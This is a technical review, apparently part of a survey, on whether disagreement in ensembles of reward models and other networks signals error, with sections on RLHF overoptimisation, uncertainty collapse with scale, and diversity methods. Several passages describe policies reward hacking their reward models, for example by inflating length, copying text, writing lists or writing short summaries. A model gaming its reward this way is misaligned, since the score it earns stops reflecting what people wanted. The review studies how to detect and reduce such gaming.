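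### Testing the role of pre-training

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) separated the effect of pre-training from that of fine-tuning. They pre-trained the T5 language model from scratch five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). Only the seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of text, differed between runs of the same size. They then fine-tuned each of the five models with five seeds, producing 25 reward models per task and size, and grouped these into pretrain ensembles and fine-tune ensembles of five models each.

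There were three tasks. On TL;DR, the policy summarises Reddit posts, and on Helpfulness it continues a conversation as an assistant. The reward models for both tasks learned from human preferences. On XSum/NLI, the policy summarises news articles, and the reward model checks whether each summary is consistent with its article.

On held-out data from the training distribution, the 25 models in each group were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. Their choices in best-of-n sampling differed much more. Pairs of the largest TL;DR models picked the same summary out of 64 in 43 per cent of cases if they shared a pre-training run and in 26 per cent if they didn't, compared with 1.6 per cent expected by chance.

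Models from the same pre-training run can share much of an error. When one of the largest models repeatedly picked the best of 64 summaries, it gave its choices an average score of 2.88. Models from other pre-training runs gave the same summaries an average of 2.35, which suggests that the first model had overrated them by about 0.53. Models from the same run gave them 2.63, only 0.25 lower than the first model's score, so comparing scores within the run would reveal less than half of the apparent error. At the two smaller model sizes, it would reveal less than a third.

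To measure quality, Eisenstein and colleagues used a larger reward model, T5-XXL, as the evaluator. The win rate is the share of prompts on which it preferred the selected response to one from the original policy. These are the results with the largest reward models, averaging the members' scores:

| Reward model | TL;DR win rate, best of 64 | Helpfulness win rate, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
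| Fine-tune ensemble | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Pretrain ensemble | 90.0% | 81.6% |

On TL;DR, fine-tuning seeds alone produced less than half of the improvement that separate pre-training did. On Helpfulness, they produced most of it.

The study also tested rules that use disagreement directly, such as subtracting the standard deviation of the members' scores from their mean. For the largest TL;DR models, this lowered the win rate from 87.3 to 87.2 per cent for the fine-tune ensemble and from 90.0 to 89.5 per cent for the pretrain ensemble. It helped slightly with the smallest models, raising the pretrain ensemble's win rate from 72.1 to 73.1 per cent. Most of the benefit therefore came from averaging, and disagreement added little.

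Reinforcement learning moves the policy further than best-of-n sampling does, so it is a harder test. The table gives the evaluator's average score on TL;DR as the KL penalty weakens and the policy has more freedom to chase the reward:

| Size of reward models | KL penalty | Single model | Fine-tune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 770 million | 0.03 | 1.51 | 1.66 | 1.85 |
| 770 million | 0.01 | 1.43 | 1.56 | 2.04 |
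| 220 million | 0.03 | −0.46 | −0.46 | −0.34 |
| 220 million | 0.01 | −1.78 | −1.31 | −0.82 |

With the 770-million-parameter models, extra freedom improved the summaries under a pretrain ensemble but worsened them under a single model or a fine-tune ensemble. With the smallest models, it worsened them under all three. With the largest, both kinds of ensemble reached about 2.4, better than the 1.7 for a single model.

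An evaluator that is itself a model can distort these comparisons. Afrin and Shihab show that independent noise in the evaluator increases the measured shared error by exactly the variance of that noise but doesn't affect disagreement. An evaluator that makes the same mistakes as the ensemble hides them instead. T5-XXL learned from the same preference data as the other reward models, so hidden mistakes are the greater concern. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison of the largest models by prompting PaLM 2, a Google model that had not seen the preference data, to judge the responses. Ensembles also outperformed single models in this evaluation, but PaLM 2 detected more reward hacking than T5-XXL had.

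### Errors that separate pre-training did not remove

On XSum/NLI, both kinds of ensemble improved only a little on a single model and differed little from each other. Eisenstein and colleagues conjecture that every reward model allowed the same simple strategy of writing very short summaries. Such summaries make few claims, so they are unlikely to contradict the article.

They found similar shared errors on the other tasks when they examined what policies wrote after reinforcement learning against pretrain ensembles of the 770-million-parameter size:

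- On Helpfulness, about half of the answers became lists, under the ensemble and under three of its five members. In the preference data, about 8 per cent of answers were lists, among preferred and rejected answers alike.
- On TL;DR, summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest sequence of characters that they shared with the original post. People had only slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying.
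- On XSum/NLI, summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers.

These reward models came from different pre-training runs, so a shared backbone can't explain the errors. But the members shared the same preference data, architecture and source of pre-training text. A weak preference for length and copying in the data could have taught every member the same association. The preference for lists is harder to explain, because lists were equally common among preferred and rejected answers.

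Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the ensembles failed to indicate uncertainty because the policy had moved to a region where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way. They add that Monte Carlo dropout may have the same problem, since it doesn't measure how far an input is from the training data either.

Penalising disagreement may not help in such a region. Suppose five reward models have learned that longer summaries are better, and their scores rise by 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 for every extra hundred characters. For a thousand extra characters, the mean score rises by 10 and the standard deviation by only 1.4. Disagreement grows with distance from the data, but the mean minus the standard deviation still rises by 8.6. The penalty would have to be more than seven standard deviations to cancel the gain from extra length. Converting the scores to probabilities makes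 the disagreement almost disappear, because all five members then assign a probability above 99.9 per cent to the longer summary being better.

Reward scores can also show disagreement where there is none. Adding a constant to all of a model's scores for one prompt changes none of its preferences, so two members can agree on every comparison and still give very different scores. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by adding a loss term that keeps the average of the two scores in each pair close to zero.

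### Does disagreement predict error?

Averaging an ensemble's members can improve a policy even if their disagreement is uninformative. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested whether the disagreement is informative. They fine-tuned all the weights of language models with 117 million to 1.3 billion parameters on human comparisons of TL;DR summaries. Each member had its own randomly initialized head and, in most experiments, trained on a random half of the data.

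The first test was active learning. If disagreement among members reflects a lack of training data, labelling the examples with the most disagreement should improve the model faster than labelling random ones. The algorithm repeatedly drew 16 comparisons and picked one to label, until it had 4,096 labels. Picking by the members' variance did not do significantly better than picking at random, and neither did two other selection rules.

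This could have happened because all the examples were about equally informative, so Gleave and Irving ran a second test that measured error directly. They trained one model on the full dataset and treated its predictions as the truth. They then trained ensembles on labels drawn from those predictions and compared each prediction's variance with its error. The rank correlation was 0.25 with three members and reached at most 0.36 with 42, which means variance accounted for at most about 13 per cent of the variation in the error ranks. Giving the members different data made no significant difference.

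The averaged predictions were nevertheless well calibrated, although the members' disagreement was a poor guide to which of them were wrong.

Gleave and Irving suspect that the members were too similar because they all started from one pre-trained model, though they didn't test this by pre-training several. Eisenstein and colleagues found that separately pre-trained reward models disagreed more, which supports part of the explanation, but they didn't measure whether the extra disagreement occurred where individual predictions were wrong. Gleave and Irving also studied only summarisation, where random selection may be unusually hard to beat.

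### A more favourable result

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, reached a more optimistic conclusion. They used a much larger reward model instead of people to label their data, and treated its scores as the truth. They compared averaging the members' scores with two conservative rules. One takes the lowest score any member gives, and the other subtracts a multiple of the members' variance from the mean. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) points out that the lowest-score rule needs no tuning.

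Coste and colleagues found that ensembles of 44-million-parameter reward models improved performance in best-of-n sampling by about 30 per cent with clean labels and 75 per cent with noisy ones. The ensembles also avoided overoptimisation, except when their rewards were averaged and the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the two conservative alternatives to averaging reduced overoptimisation but eliminated it only with a KL penalty. With noise in 25 per cent of the labels, a penalty of 0.01 was enough, while a single reward model needed 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance.

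In these experiments, disagreement between members was informative, since the rules that used it succeeded where averaging failed. Label noise may be the reason, because a small reward model that fits wrong labels can make errors that other members don't make, and a conservative rule can detect the resulting disagreement. Eisenstein and colleagues found the clearest gain from conservative rules with their smallest TL;DR models, which fits this explanation.

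The synthetic labels probably matter as well, because the experiment can't detect a bias that the ensemble shares with the large reward model that supplied them. If the large model overrates long answers, a small one that does the same has made no error by the study's definition. Eisenstein and colleagues had human labels, so they could compare the policy's tendencies with what people had preferred. They also trained each policy roughly to convergence at each penalty, whereas Coste and colleagues tracked score and KL divergence during training, which can end before the worst overoptimisation appears.

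The three studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Ensembles improve on single reward models, and conservative rules help when members make different errors. But Gleave and Irving found that disagreement correlates only weakly with error on a realistic task, so much of the error does not appear as disagreement.

### Dropout, heads and adapters compared

*RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison from ETH Zurich, tested four ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty:

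- 20 small heads on the features of a frozen backbone
- 8 LoRA adapters of rank 16, each with its own head
- Monte Carlo dropout with 20 masks before the last layer of a fine-tuned model
- one linear head with an approximate Bayesian posterior over its weights.

The backbones were Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and Skywork models, which are Qwen3 models already tuned on about 26 million preference pairs. Adapters and dropout took too much compute to test above 4 billion parameters. The reward models were trained on three preference datasets, with about 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons, and evaluated on RewardBench, a separate collection covering chat, safety and reasoning.

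Each method gave every response a score with an interval around it. A prediction counted as confident if the intervals of the two responses didn't overlap. *RewardUQ*'s ranking score rewards confident right predictions and penalises confident wrong ones:

CT/(T + 0.2F) − CF/(F + 0.2T)

T and F are the shares of predictions that are right and wrong, CT is the share that are confident and right, and CF is the share that are confident and wrong. A model that is right 80 per cent of the time scores 0.58 if 60 per cent of all its predictions are confident and right and 5 per cent are confident and wrong. If it were confident about every prediction, it would score 0.40. When all the members make the same error, their agreement narrows the intervals, which lowers the score.

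The Bayesian head ranked highest in most settings, but the ensemble of heads did better on one of the three training sets. The choice of backbone mattered more. Both methods that rely on frozen features did much better with Skywork's backbones than with generic ones. With generic backbones, they did worse than the LoRA ensemble and dropout, whose training changes the features. This fits the feature-collision argument, since a head can't use a distinction missing from its input, though better features also improve accuracy in general. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites an earlier comparison, which similarly found that LoRA ensembles resisted reward hacking better than linear heads on a shared backbone.

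The methods differed little in calibration. ECE was mostly below 0.10 for all of them, and a similar measure of how far the true preference rate fell outside the predicted bounds was mostly below 0.04.

Dropout's respectable result came from applying masks at rates of 0.05 or 0.1 to a model that had trained with them, not from masks inside an adapter. *RewardUQ* also left out reinforcement learning, so its responses had not been optimised to exploit the reward models' errors. A later audit by Afrin and Shihab did search for high scores, using ensembles drawn from five models in three families. They conclude that disagreement becomes a less reliable diagnostic as the search widens.

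### Conditions for a shared error

| Condition | Status |
|---|---|
| A frozen backbone gives an unfamiliar input the same features as a familiar one | Proved for any set of heads; only a tendency once adapters change the features |
| Members share a backbone, and backbones differ in how often they lead to an error on the input | Proved by Cohen and colleagues to make joint error more likely; nobody has measured by how much |
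| The shared tuning data contain no example of a rare group | Proved by Cohen and colleagues for a worst case without pre-trained knowledge |
| Reward models come from the same pre-training run | Measured by Eisenstein and colleagues: the copies miss more of each other's errors |
| Optimisation pushes a policy towards a surface feature that the reward models overrate | Measured by Eisenstein and colleagues, even with separate pre-training; their explanation, that the models extrapolate alike, is conjectured |
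| The task allows one simple strategy that every reward model scores highly | Conjectured by Eisenstein and colleagues for factual summaries |
| Fine-tuned copies stay too close to one pre-trained model for their disagreement to track error | The weak correlation is measured; the cause is conjectured by Gleave and Irving |

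## Does disagreement shrink as models grow?

Several experiments have found that copies of a larger model disagree less about unfamiliar inputs than copies of a smaller one, even though the larger model has more ways to fit the same data. Kirsch calls this epistemic uncertainty collapse, and proves that it must happen in an ensemble whose members are themselves ensembles. A single wide network may average internally in a similar way, but this is only a hypothesis.

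### When each member is an average

Suppose a researcher trains many networks from different seeds and divides them into S groups of M. Each group averages its M predictions and counts as one member of the ensemble. As M grows, each group's average approaches the average over all the networks that training could have produced, by the law of large numbers. That limit is the same for every group, so the groups converge to the same prediction and the mutual information between them goes to zero. This happens on every input, even those where the individual networks disagree sharply.

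The disagreement has moved inside the groups. The chain rule for mutual information splits the disagreement among all S × M networks into two parts:

I(all networks) = I(between groups) + I(within groups)

The last term is the average disagreement within a group. For example, suppose half of all training runs produce a network that gives "yes" a probability of 0.9, and the other half produce one that gives it 0.1. The average prediction is 0.5, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit, of which 0.531 bits are disagreement. With many groups, those 0.531 bits divide as follows:

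| Networks per group | Between groups (bits) | Within groups (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.531 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.126 | 0.405 |
| 16 | 0.029 | 0.502 |

A user who saw only the averages of groups of 16 networks would attribute 97 per cent of the uncertainty to noise, even though the input and the networks had not changed.

Kirsch fitted small networks to four noisy points from a sine curve and formed ten groups, with 1 to 64 networks in each. Disagreement between the groups fell as they grew, even far from the four points. Ensembles of random forests, which average decision trees instead of networks, behaved the same way, so the effect isn't limited to neural networks.

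A larger test used 24 convolutional networks (Wide-ResNet-28-1) trained on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of animals and vehicles. Kirsch grouped the networks in seven ways, from 24 groups of one to two groups of 12, and tested them on SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. As the groups grew, mutual information on the house numbers fell, and its AUROC for distinguishing SVHN from CIFAR-10 images gradually worsened. The drop in AUROC was modest, but Kirsch considered it enough to separate the best detection methods from simple baselines.

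This design probably exaggerates the effect, because the number of groups fell from 24 to 2 as their size rose, and two members disagree on average only about half as much as an unlimited ensemble. The difference between two predictions is also a noisy score, which may explain some of the lost AUROC.

### Wider networks on MNIST

A wide layer sums the contributions of many units, and many image models average their features over all positions in the image. Kirsch hypothesizes that these sums act like the group averages, so that an ensemble of wide networks is already an ensemble of ensembles. The proof doesn't apply here, because the units of one network train together to reduce a single loss, while the networks in a group train separately.

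Kirsch trained ensembles of ten networks on the handwritten digits of MNIST. The networks had two hidden layers, with 64 and 32 units at the base width and up to 128 times as many in the widest version. Pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST served as unfamiliar input. In this table, the AUROC is for detecting the clothing by mutual information:

| Width | Mutual information, digits | Mutual information, clothing | AUROC |
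|---|---|---|---|
| ×1 | 0.040 | 0.228 | 0.824 |
| ×4 | 0.023 | 0.192 | 0.840 |
| ×8 | 0.018 | 0.162 | 0.842 |
| ×32 | 0.011 | 0.110 | 0.847 |
| ×128 | 0.010 | 0.110 | 0.848 |

Mutual information fell by half on the clothing and by three quarters on the digits, so the average score for clothing rose from about 6 times the average for digits to about 12 times. Detection improved slightly despite the lower scores. Lower scores can rank the inputs just as well if the scores for digits fall faster than those for clothing.

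Anyone who replaces a model with a larger one has to set a new threshold for unfamiliar inputs. With a threshold of 0.15, for example, the average clothing picture would count as unfamiliar at the base width but not at 32 times that width.

### Large networks with little data

Detection sometimes fails when disagreement shrinks. Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, varied network size and training set size together. They used ensembles of ten networks with two hidden layers and, separately, Monte Carlo dropout at a rate of 0.5. In theory, disagreement should fall with more data and rise with more parameters. On MNIST, it fell with both. On CIFAR-10, it dipped for large networks trained on few images, where it should have been highest. This dip is the "hole" in the paper's title.

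In that region, mutual information was worse than chance at distinguishing SVHN images from CIFAR-10 images. It was also worse than chance for small networks trained on many images, a result Fellaji and Pennerath could not explain. It worked well for large networks trained on many images, so size alone was not the problem. With fewer than a thousand training images, disagreement in an ensemble of ten ResNet-18 networks (a larger convolutional design) oddly rose as the training set grew, and it was about the same on right and wrong answers.

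Fine-tuning also combines a large network with few examples, so these results are a reason for concern. But the networks in these experiments were trained from scratch on a few hundred photographs and learned very little. A fine-tuned model starts with useful features, and the experiments don't show whether the hole appears there too.

### Extracting sub-models

If a wide network averages many sub-models, it should be possible to extract some of them. Kirsch trained ten sets of masks on one MNIST network of 64 times the base width, each set keeping only some rows and columns of every weight matrix. Training rewarded masks that differed from one another and kept the loss on the digits low. The ten sub-models nearly matched the mutual information of ten separately trained networks of the same width and came close to narrower networks at detecting clothing. But the entropy of their averaged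 prediction was worse at detecting clothing than the entropy of the original network's prediction.

This is weak evidence for the hypothesis. The procedure selects sub-models because they differ, and a large network may contain ten different working sub-models even if it doesn't normally average them. Kirsch accepts that the results don't establish the mechanism.

A second method needs no training. ResNets compute features for each tile of an image, average them, and apply a linear layer to the average. Applying the linear layer to each tile first and then averaging gives the same scores, so the model's output is an average of the tiles' scores. Kirsch removed the averaging from pre-trained models and treated each tile's scores as an ensemble member's prediction, with up to 49 members for three ResNet-type models and 256 for MaxViT, a vision transformer.

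The test was whether accuracy was higher on photographs with low uncertainty. Kirsch measured this by a covariance, for which higher is better:

| Model | Entropy of the single model | Mutual information, most members |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 0.046 | 0.054 |
| Wide ResNet-101-2 | 0.044 | 0.050 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 0.046 | 0.043 |
| MaxViT | 0.043 | 0.037 |

Giving more weight to tiles with higher scores brought MaxViT back to 0.043. Kirsch describes the results as mixed but promising. Tiles can also disagree because they show different things. A dog in one corner and grass in another will produce conflicting scores even if the model recognises both. The photographs came from ImageNet-v2, a new test set for models trained on ImageNet, so the experiment provides little evidence about unfamiliar input.

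### What vanishes at infinite width

Kirsch also links the hypothesis to the theory of infinitely wide networks, and writes that such networks converge to the same function whatever their random starting weights. This is too strong as a general claim, because *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) shows that when such networks train with squared error, their predictions are draws from a Gaussian process and can still differ with the starting weights.

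The neural tangent kernel K shows which part of the randomness survives. Let f₀ be the function that a network computes before training, and let X and y be the training inputs and answers. A very wide network that trains until it fits every answer ends at

f(x) = K(x, X)K(X, X)⁻¹y + [f₀(x) − K(x, X)K(X, X)⁻¹f₀(X)]

Here K(x, X) lists the kernel overlaps between x and the training inputs, and K(X, X) lists those among the training inputs. The random starting weights affect both K and f₀. As the width grows, K approaches the same value for every seed. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021) gives the variance of a finite network around this linear limit as proportional to 1/width, so quadrupling the width halves the standard deviation from this source.

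But f₀ remains random. The bracket is zero on the training inputs and equals f₀(x) on inputs that don't overlap with them, so the members still disagree where they have no data. That may be why mutual information on the clothing levelled off at 0.11 in Kirsch's widest networks. *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* cites earlier work showing that this remaining disagreement is not quite Bayesian, because it doesn't match the posterior of any Gaussian process.

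If all members start from the same function, the bracketed term is the same for all of them and they end up identical. This applies to an ensemble of fine-tuned copies without a new head. Kirsch's conclusion therefore fits fine-tuned copies better than networks trained from scratch, provided that the model is very wide, the weights barely move, and training uses squared error and continues to an exact fit. LoRA is a partial exception because its random matrix A makes the members' kernels differ by an amount that depends on the rank, so widening the backbone at a fixed rank of 8 wouldn't remove the differences.

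### Disagreement as sensitivity to size

*Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2024) analyses a simpler model in which all the randomness vanishes. The model computes D random, untrained features of the input and fits a linear layer to N examples by gradient descent from zero. When D is larger than N, it can fit the data exactly. Under mild conditions on the features, the average of infinitely many such models equals a single infinitely wide one.

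The variance among the members is therefore the expected squared difference between one member's prediction and the infinitely wide model's. It measures how much a prediction would change if the model had more features, not how much it would change with more data.

The two coincide, up to a constant, when the features are Gaussian. The variance is then

Var(x) = C · v(x) / (D − N − 1)

where v(x) is the posterior variance of a Gaussian process, a standard Bayesian measure of ignorance, and C is the same for every input. With 100 examples, going from 200 features to 2,000 divides the variance by about 19 but leaves the ranking of the inputs, and so the AUROC, exactly as it was. With other features, the remaining factor can depend on x, so the variance may rank inputs differently from v(x). Dern and colleagues plotted an example with ReLU features and six training points in which the two differed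 substantially.

The theorem covers regression with features that differ between members. Heads on one frozen backbone lack even this source of disagreement.

### Language models of different sizes

The trend with size also depends on the estimator. In *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2025) found that disagreement between dropout passes fell slowly as vision transformers grew, but showed little or no trend in ResNets of 11.7 to 60.2 million parameters. When they trained the same ResNet designs with IVON, an optimiser that learns a distribution over the weights, epistemic uncertainty rose with size.

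*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) measured disagreement in next-token prediction on recent web text. Its main measure, the spread, is the members' average loss minus the loss after pooling their log probabilities, and it is zero when the members agree. In every model family fitted, the spread shrank roughly as N^−γ, where N is the number of parameters and γ is between 0.08 and 0.20. Ten times as many parameters therefore reduce disagreement by 17 to 37 per cent, a slower decline than the word "collapse" suggests. Mutual information showed a similar trend.

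The error that remained after pooling, which includes any error the members share, fell faster than disagreement did. For one family trained from several seeds on C4, a collection of web text, the fitted curves imply that a tenfold increase in size cuts disagreement by 31 per cent and the avoidable loss left after pooling by 42 per cent. Disagreement then accounts for a growing share of the models' avoidable loss. How fast that share grows depends on an uncertain estimate of the loss that no model could avoid.

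Spread was higher on specialised text such as chess games, chemical formulas and formal proofs, but it declined there too as models grew. It declined more slowly on hard-to-predict tokens, much as mutual information in Kirsch's networks declined more slowly on clothing than on digits. In the larger models, spread was also better than entropy at identifying contexts where a model's predictions were far from those of a fixed reference model.

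These results come mostly from models pre-trained separately, and shared training removes much of the disagreement. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also trained small models that predict text one byte at a time. They split copies off a single run and gave each copy the remaining data in a different order. According to their fitted curve, splitting halfway through loses about 63 per cent of the spread that separate seeds produce. When copies split five eighths of the way through, training only LoRA adapters from then on produced between a quarter and half the spread of training all the weights. Even adapters with a rank of half the model's width produced less than half the spread of full training.

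That experiment used adapters to continue pre-training rather than to learn a new task. Rosso and colleagues did fine-tune a language model, Microsoft's Phi-2, using an approximate Bayesian posterior over its LoRA weights. Its uncertainty stayed flat regardless of how much fine-tuning data they used. They attribute this to the far larger amount of pre-training data, but they tested only one model size. Among Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models, copies of the largest model exposed a greater share of one another's errors than copies of the smaller models did. This is the opposite of what we would expect if disagreement simply collapsed as models grew, though the result concerns reward scores on responses selected to score highly.

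None of these studies measured mutual information on near-shift questions across backbone sizes while keeping the task, adapter rank and training settings fixed. Such a test would have to report both AUROC and the average score, because the two moved in opposite directions in Kirsch's MNIST networks.

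## What has been tried to make disagreement informative again?

Fine-tuned copies of one model start from nearly the same function and train on the same examples, while the size of the noise in adapter dropout has little to do with evidence. Most proposed repairs therefore either make the ensemble members differ more or learn how much noise to apply to each part of the adapter. Others try to stop fine-tuning from overwriting what the model learned in pretraining.

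### Different sub-networks of one model

Kobayashi, Kiyono and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Lottery Tickets Boost Ensemble from a Single Pretrained Model*, built an ensemble from a single BERT by removing different weights for each member. To make each member, they fine-tuned the model, removed the 10 per cent of weights closest to zero, and reset the others to their pre-trained values, repeating these steps until 30 per cent of the weights were gone. They then fine-tuned the remaining sub-network.

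Changing only the seed produced sub-networks that overlapped by 99 per cent. To make them differ, Kobayashi and colleagues penalised the size of a different random selection of weights for each member, which pushed those weights towards zero and made the next round of pruning likely to remove them. On MRPC, a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, individual members scored about 83.5 whether they were ordinary copies or these sub-networks. Averaging five ordinary copies raised the score to 84.3, while averaging five sub-networks raised it to 85.1. Since the individual members were about equally good, the extra gain came from their differences.

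The linear approximation of fine-tuning suggests why this works. Removing weights changes the function that a member computes before fine-tuning, so members can disagree even on inputs whose gradients don't overlap with those of the tuning data. But this disagreement measures how much an answer depends on the removed weights. If one member has lost the weights that store a well-known fact, the members will disagree about it even though the full model answers correctly.

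On four other tasks, the sub-networks were less accurate than the full model, so despite their extra diversity, their ensembles often failed to beat an ordinary one. On film reviews (SST-2), averaging added 0.81 points for sub-networks with 20 per cent of the weights removed and 0.55 for full copies, but the final scores were nearly equal, at 91.90 and 91.93. Kobayashi and colleagues measured performance and diversity on each task's own data, so their results don't show whether the sub-networks disagree more on unfamiliar questions.

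A more direct approach adds a reward for disagreement to the training loss. Kobayashi and colleagues describe most ways of introducing diversity as unstable, though some have improved ensembles on small image datasets. If the reward for fine-tuned copies depends only on their outputs for the tuning examples, its gradient is a combination of the same gradients g(xᵢ) used in ordinary training. In the linear approximation, the reward can therefore change the coefficients cᵢ but can't create disagreement on an input that has no kernel overlap with those examples. Rewarding disagreement on other, unlabelled inputs would avoid this limit, but the copies would then learn to disagree on those inputs whether or not they could otherwise predict the answers correctly.

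### Members with different pre-training

Eisenstein and colleagues used separately pre-trained reward models that differed only in their seeds, and the models still shared some errors. A further step would be to combine models with different pre-training data or methods.

Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, compared 82 image models to see which differences in training matter most. They paired a standard ResNet-50 with models that differed from it in seed, settings, architecture, training objective or dataset. In the main comparison, all the models scored 74 to 78 per cent on ImageNet. The more the training differed, the more often exactly one of the two models was right. Averaging ResNet-50 (76.5 per cent) with ALIGN (75.5 per cent), which was trained on a different dataset of captioned images, gave 83.4 per cent. By comparison, Lakshminarayanan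 and colleagues gained about 3 points from five ImageNet networks that differed only in random initialisation and data order.

Errors on different images don't guarantee a better ensemble, however. Let ā be the average accuracy of two models, e the share of images on which exactly one of them is right, and c the share of those images that their averaged prediction gets right. Both models are right on ā − e/2 of the images, so the ensemble's accuracy is

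ā + e(c − ½)

apart from the occasional image that both models get wrong but their average gets right. If c is one half, the ensemble is no better than its average member, whether the models differ on 10 per cent of the images or 30. The pair must also have one model that is surer when it is right than the other is when it is wrong.

Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues found that c also rose as the training methods diverged, because each model tended to be more confident on images that only it classified correctly. CLIP was better at human-made objects and ResNet-50 at nature. By the formula, the pairing with ALIGN needs an e of at least 14.8 per cent to reach an accuracy of 83.4 per cent. Other pairings gained much less. Adding ALIGN raised one model's accuracy from 82.9 to 83.2 per cent and a weaker model's from 80.9 to 84.9 per cent.

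Combining language models from different developers may help less. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier comparison in which two models that were both wrong on a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, against about 33 per cent by chance. Such agreement was more common when the models shared a developer or a base architecture, and when both were accurate overall. An ensemble of the best available models may therefore be the most likely to agree on an error.

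Pavlíček and colleagues tested whether a model from another family would catch errors that models of one family share. Their system checked 300 factual claims against prepared passages. Two roles proposed quotations for or against a claim, and an auditor judged what each quotation established. The system then either issued a verdict, which they call a certificate, or abstained. Qwen 3.5 27B filled every role in one setup, and Gemma 4 31B replaced it as the auditor in the other.

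The auditor from another family did not make the certificates more reliable. With Qwen as the auditor, 79 per cent of 153 certificates were correct, and with Gemma, 77 per cent of 168. Nor were the certificates more independent of the errors that a single Qwen judge made on the same claims. To measure this, Pavlíček and colleagues compared how often the system and the judge were both right or both wrong (c_obs) with how often this would happen if their errors were independent (c_exp):

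κ = (c_obs − c_exp)/(1 − c_exp)

Two procedures that are each right 80 per cent of the time would both be right or both be wrong on 68 per cent of claims by chance. If the actual figure is 84 per cent, κ, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.5. The correction is needed because accurate models often agree even when they share no errors.

This is only indirect evidence about ensembles. An auditor doesn't answer the question independently, since it reads the same passages as the other roles and can accept only findings the proposing model put forward. The sample was also too small to detect a difference smaller than about 6 percentage points in the share of correct verdicts. But the result is a reason to measure shared errors instead of assuming that models with different names make different errors.

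### Protecting earlier knowledge

Fine-tuning can also make members confidently wrong about material that they had once learned. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) adds a penalty for changing weights that mattered for the earlier data. If θ* is the set of weights after earlier training and L is the loss on the new data, fine-tuning minimises

L(θ) + λ Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

Fᵢ is the Fisher information of weight i, which measures how sensitive the model's predictions on the earlier data are to that weight. With λ = 1, moving a weight by 0.1 adds 1 to the penalty if its Fisher information is 100 and 0.0001 if it is 0.01. Unlike ordinary weight decay, which applies the same coefficient to every weight, this penalty lets ensemble members move apart in directions that had little effect on predictions for the earlier data.

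Susmelj, Macuglia and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty modeling for fine-tuned implicit functions*, combined this penalty with Monte Carlo dropout, with an ensemble of four networks each trained separately on both the earlier and the new data, and with a method they call Dropsembles. Dropsembles trains one network with dropout on the earlier data, draws four dropout masks, and fine-tunes the four thinned networks separately, keeping each mask fixed. Like Kobayashi and colleagues' sub-networks, these members share one pre-training run but start fine-tuning from different functions.

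Their toy problem has two classes of points on a plane, separated by a wavy boundary. The networks learned from 1,000 earlier points and then from 50 new points in a somewhat different region. All values are percentages:

| Method | Accuracy, earlier data | ECE, earlier data | Accuracy, new data | ECE, new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 59.0 | 40.0 | 90.5 | 11.5 |
| Monte Carlo dropout with EWC | 66.8 | 33.0 | 86.5 | 10.5 |
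| Dropsembles | 59.2 | 39.8 | 90.5 | 9.2 |
| Dropsembles with EWC | 96.2 | 5.8 | 93.5 | 7.0 |
| Ensemble | 56.5 | 42.5 | 90.0 | 8.5 |
| Ensemble with EWC | 95.8 | 7.5 | 95.5 | 5.5 |

Without EWC, the ensemble had an accuracy of 56.5 per cent and an ECE of 42.5 per cent on the earlier data. If it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 99 per cent. The members had forgotten the earlier region and agreed on wrong answers there, even though each had been trained on it separately. With EWC, accuracy rose by 39 points and ECE fell by 35. Most of the improvement in calibration came from correcting the answers, so it is little evidence of whether the members would disagree in a region that neither dataset covered.

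The gains were smaller in reconstruction tasks, where a network predicts which points lie inside an object. Susmelj and colleagues trained networks on images of the digit 7, then fine-tuned them on single rotated, partly hidden images. The Dice score, which measures the overlap between the predicted and true shapes, rose from 62.6 to 69.3 per cent for the ensemble and from 64.1 to 70.3 per cent for Dropsembles. In the example they plotted, the ensembles with EWC were most uncertain in the damaged parts of the image, where an informative uncertainty estimate should be high. For aeroplane shapes, EWC improved the Dice score by less than 1.2 points with every method.

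The largest test reconstructed the lower spine in three dimensions. The networks learned from a synthetic anatomical model and then adapted to damaged versions of shapes they had not seen:

| Method | Dice score (%) | Hausdorff distance | Hours of initial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 84.8 | 18.2 | 48 |
| Dropsembles | 86.8 | 11.4 | 48 |
| Dropsembles with EWC | 86.9 | 10.9 | 48 |
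| Ensemble | 86.5 | 10.5 | 192 |

The Hausdorff distance is the largest gap between the predicted and the true surface, so lower is better. EWC barely changed the Dice score and slightly reduced the Hausdorff distance. All differences between Dropsembles and the ensemble were smaller than the variation between test shapes. The main benefit of Dropsembles was needing a quarter of the initial training. The dropout network had the same ECE as the ensemble, 3.9 per cent, but its individual samples were noisy and often not plausible spines.

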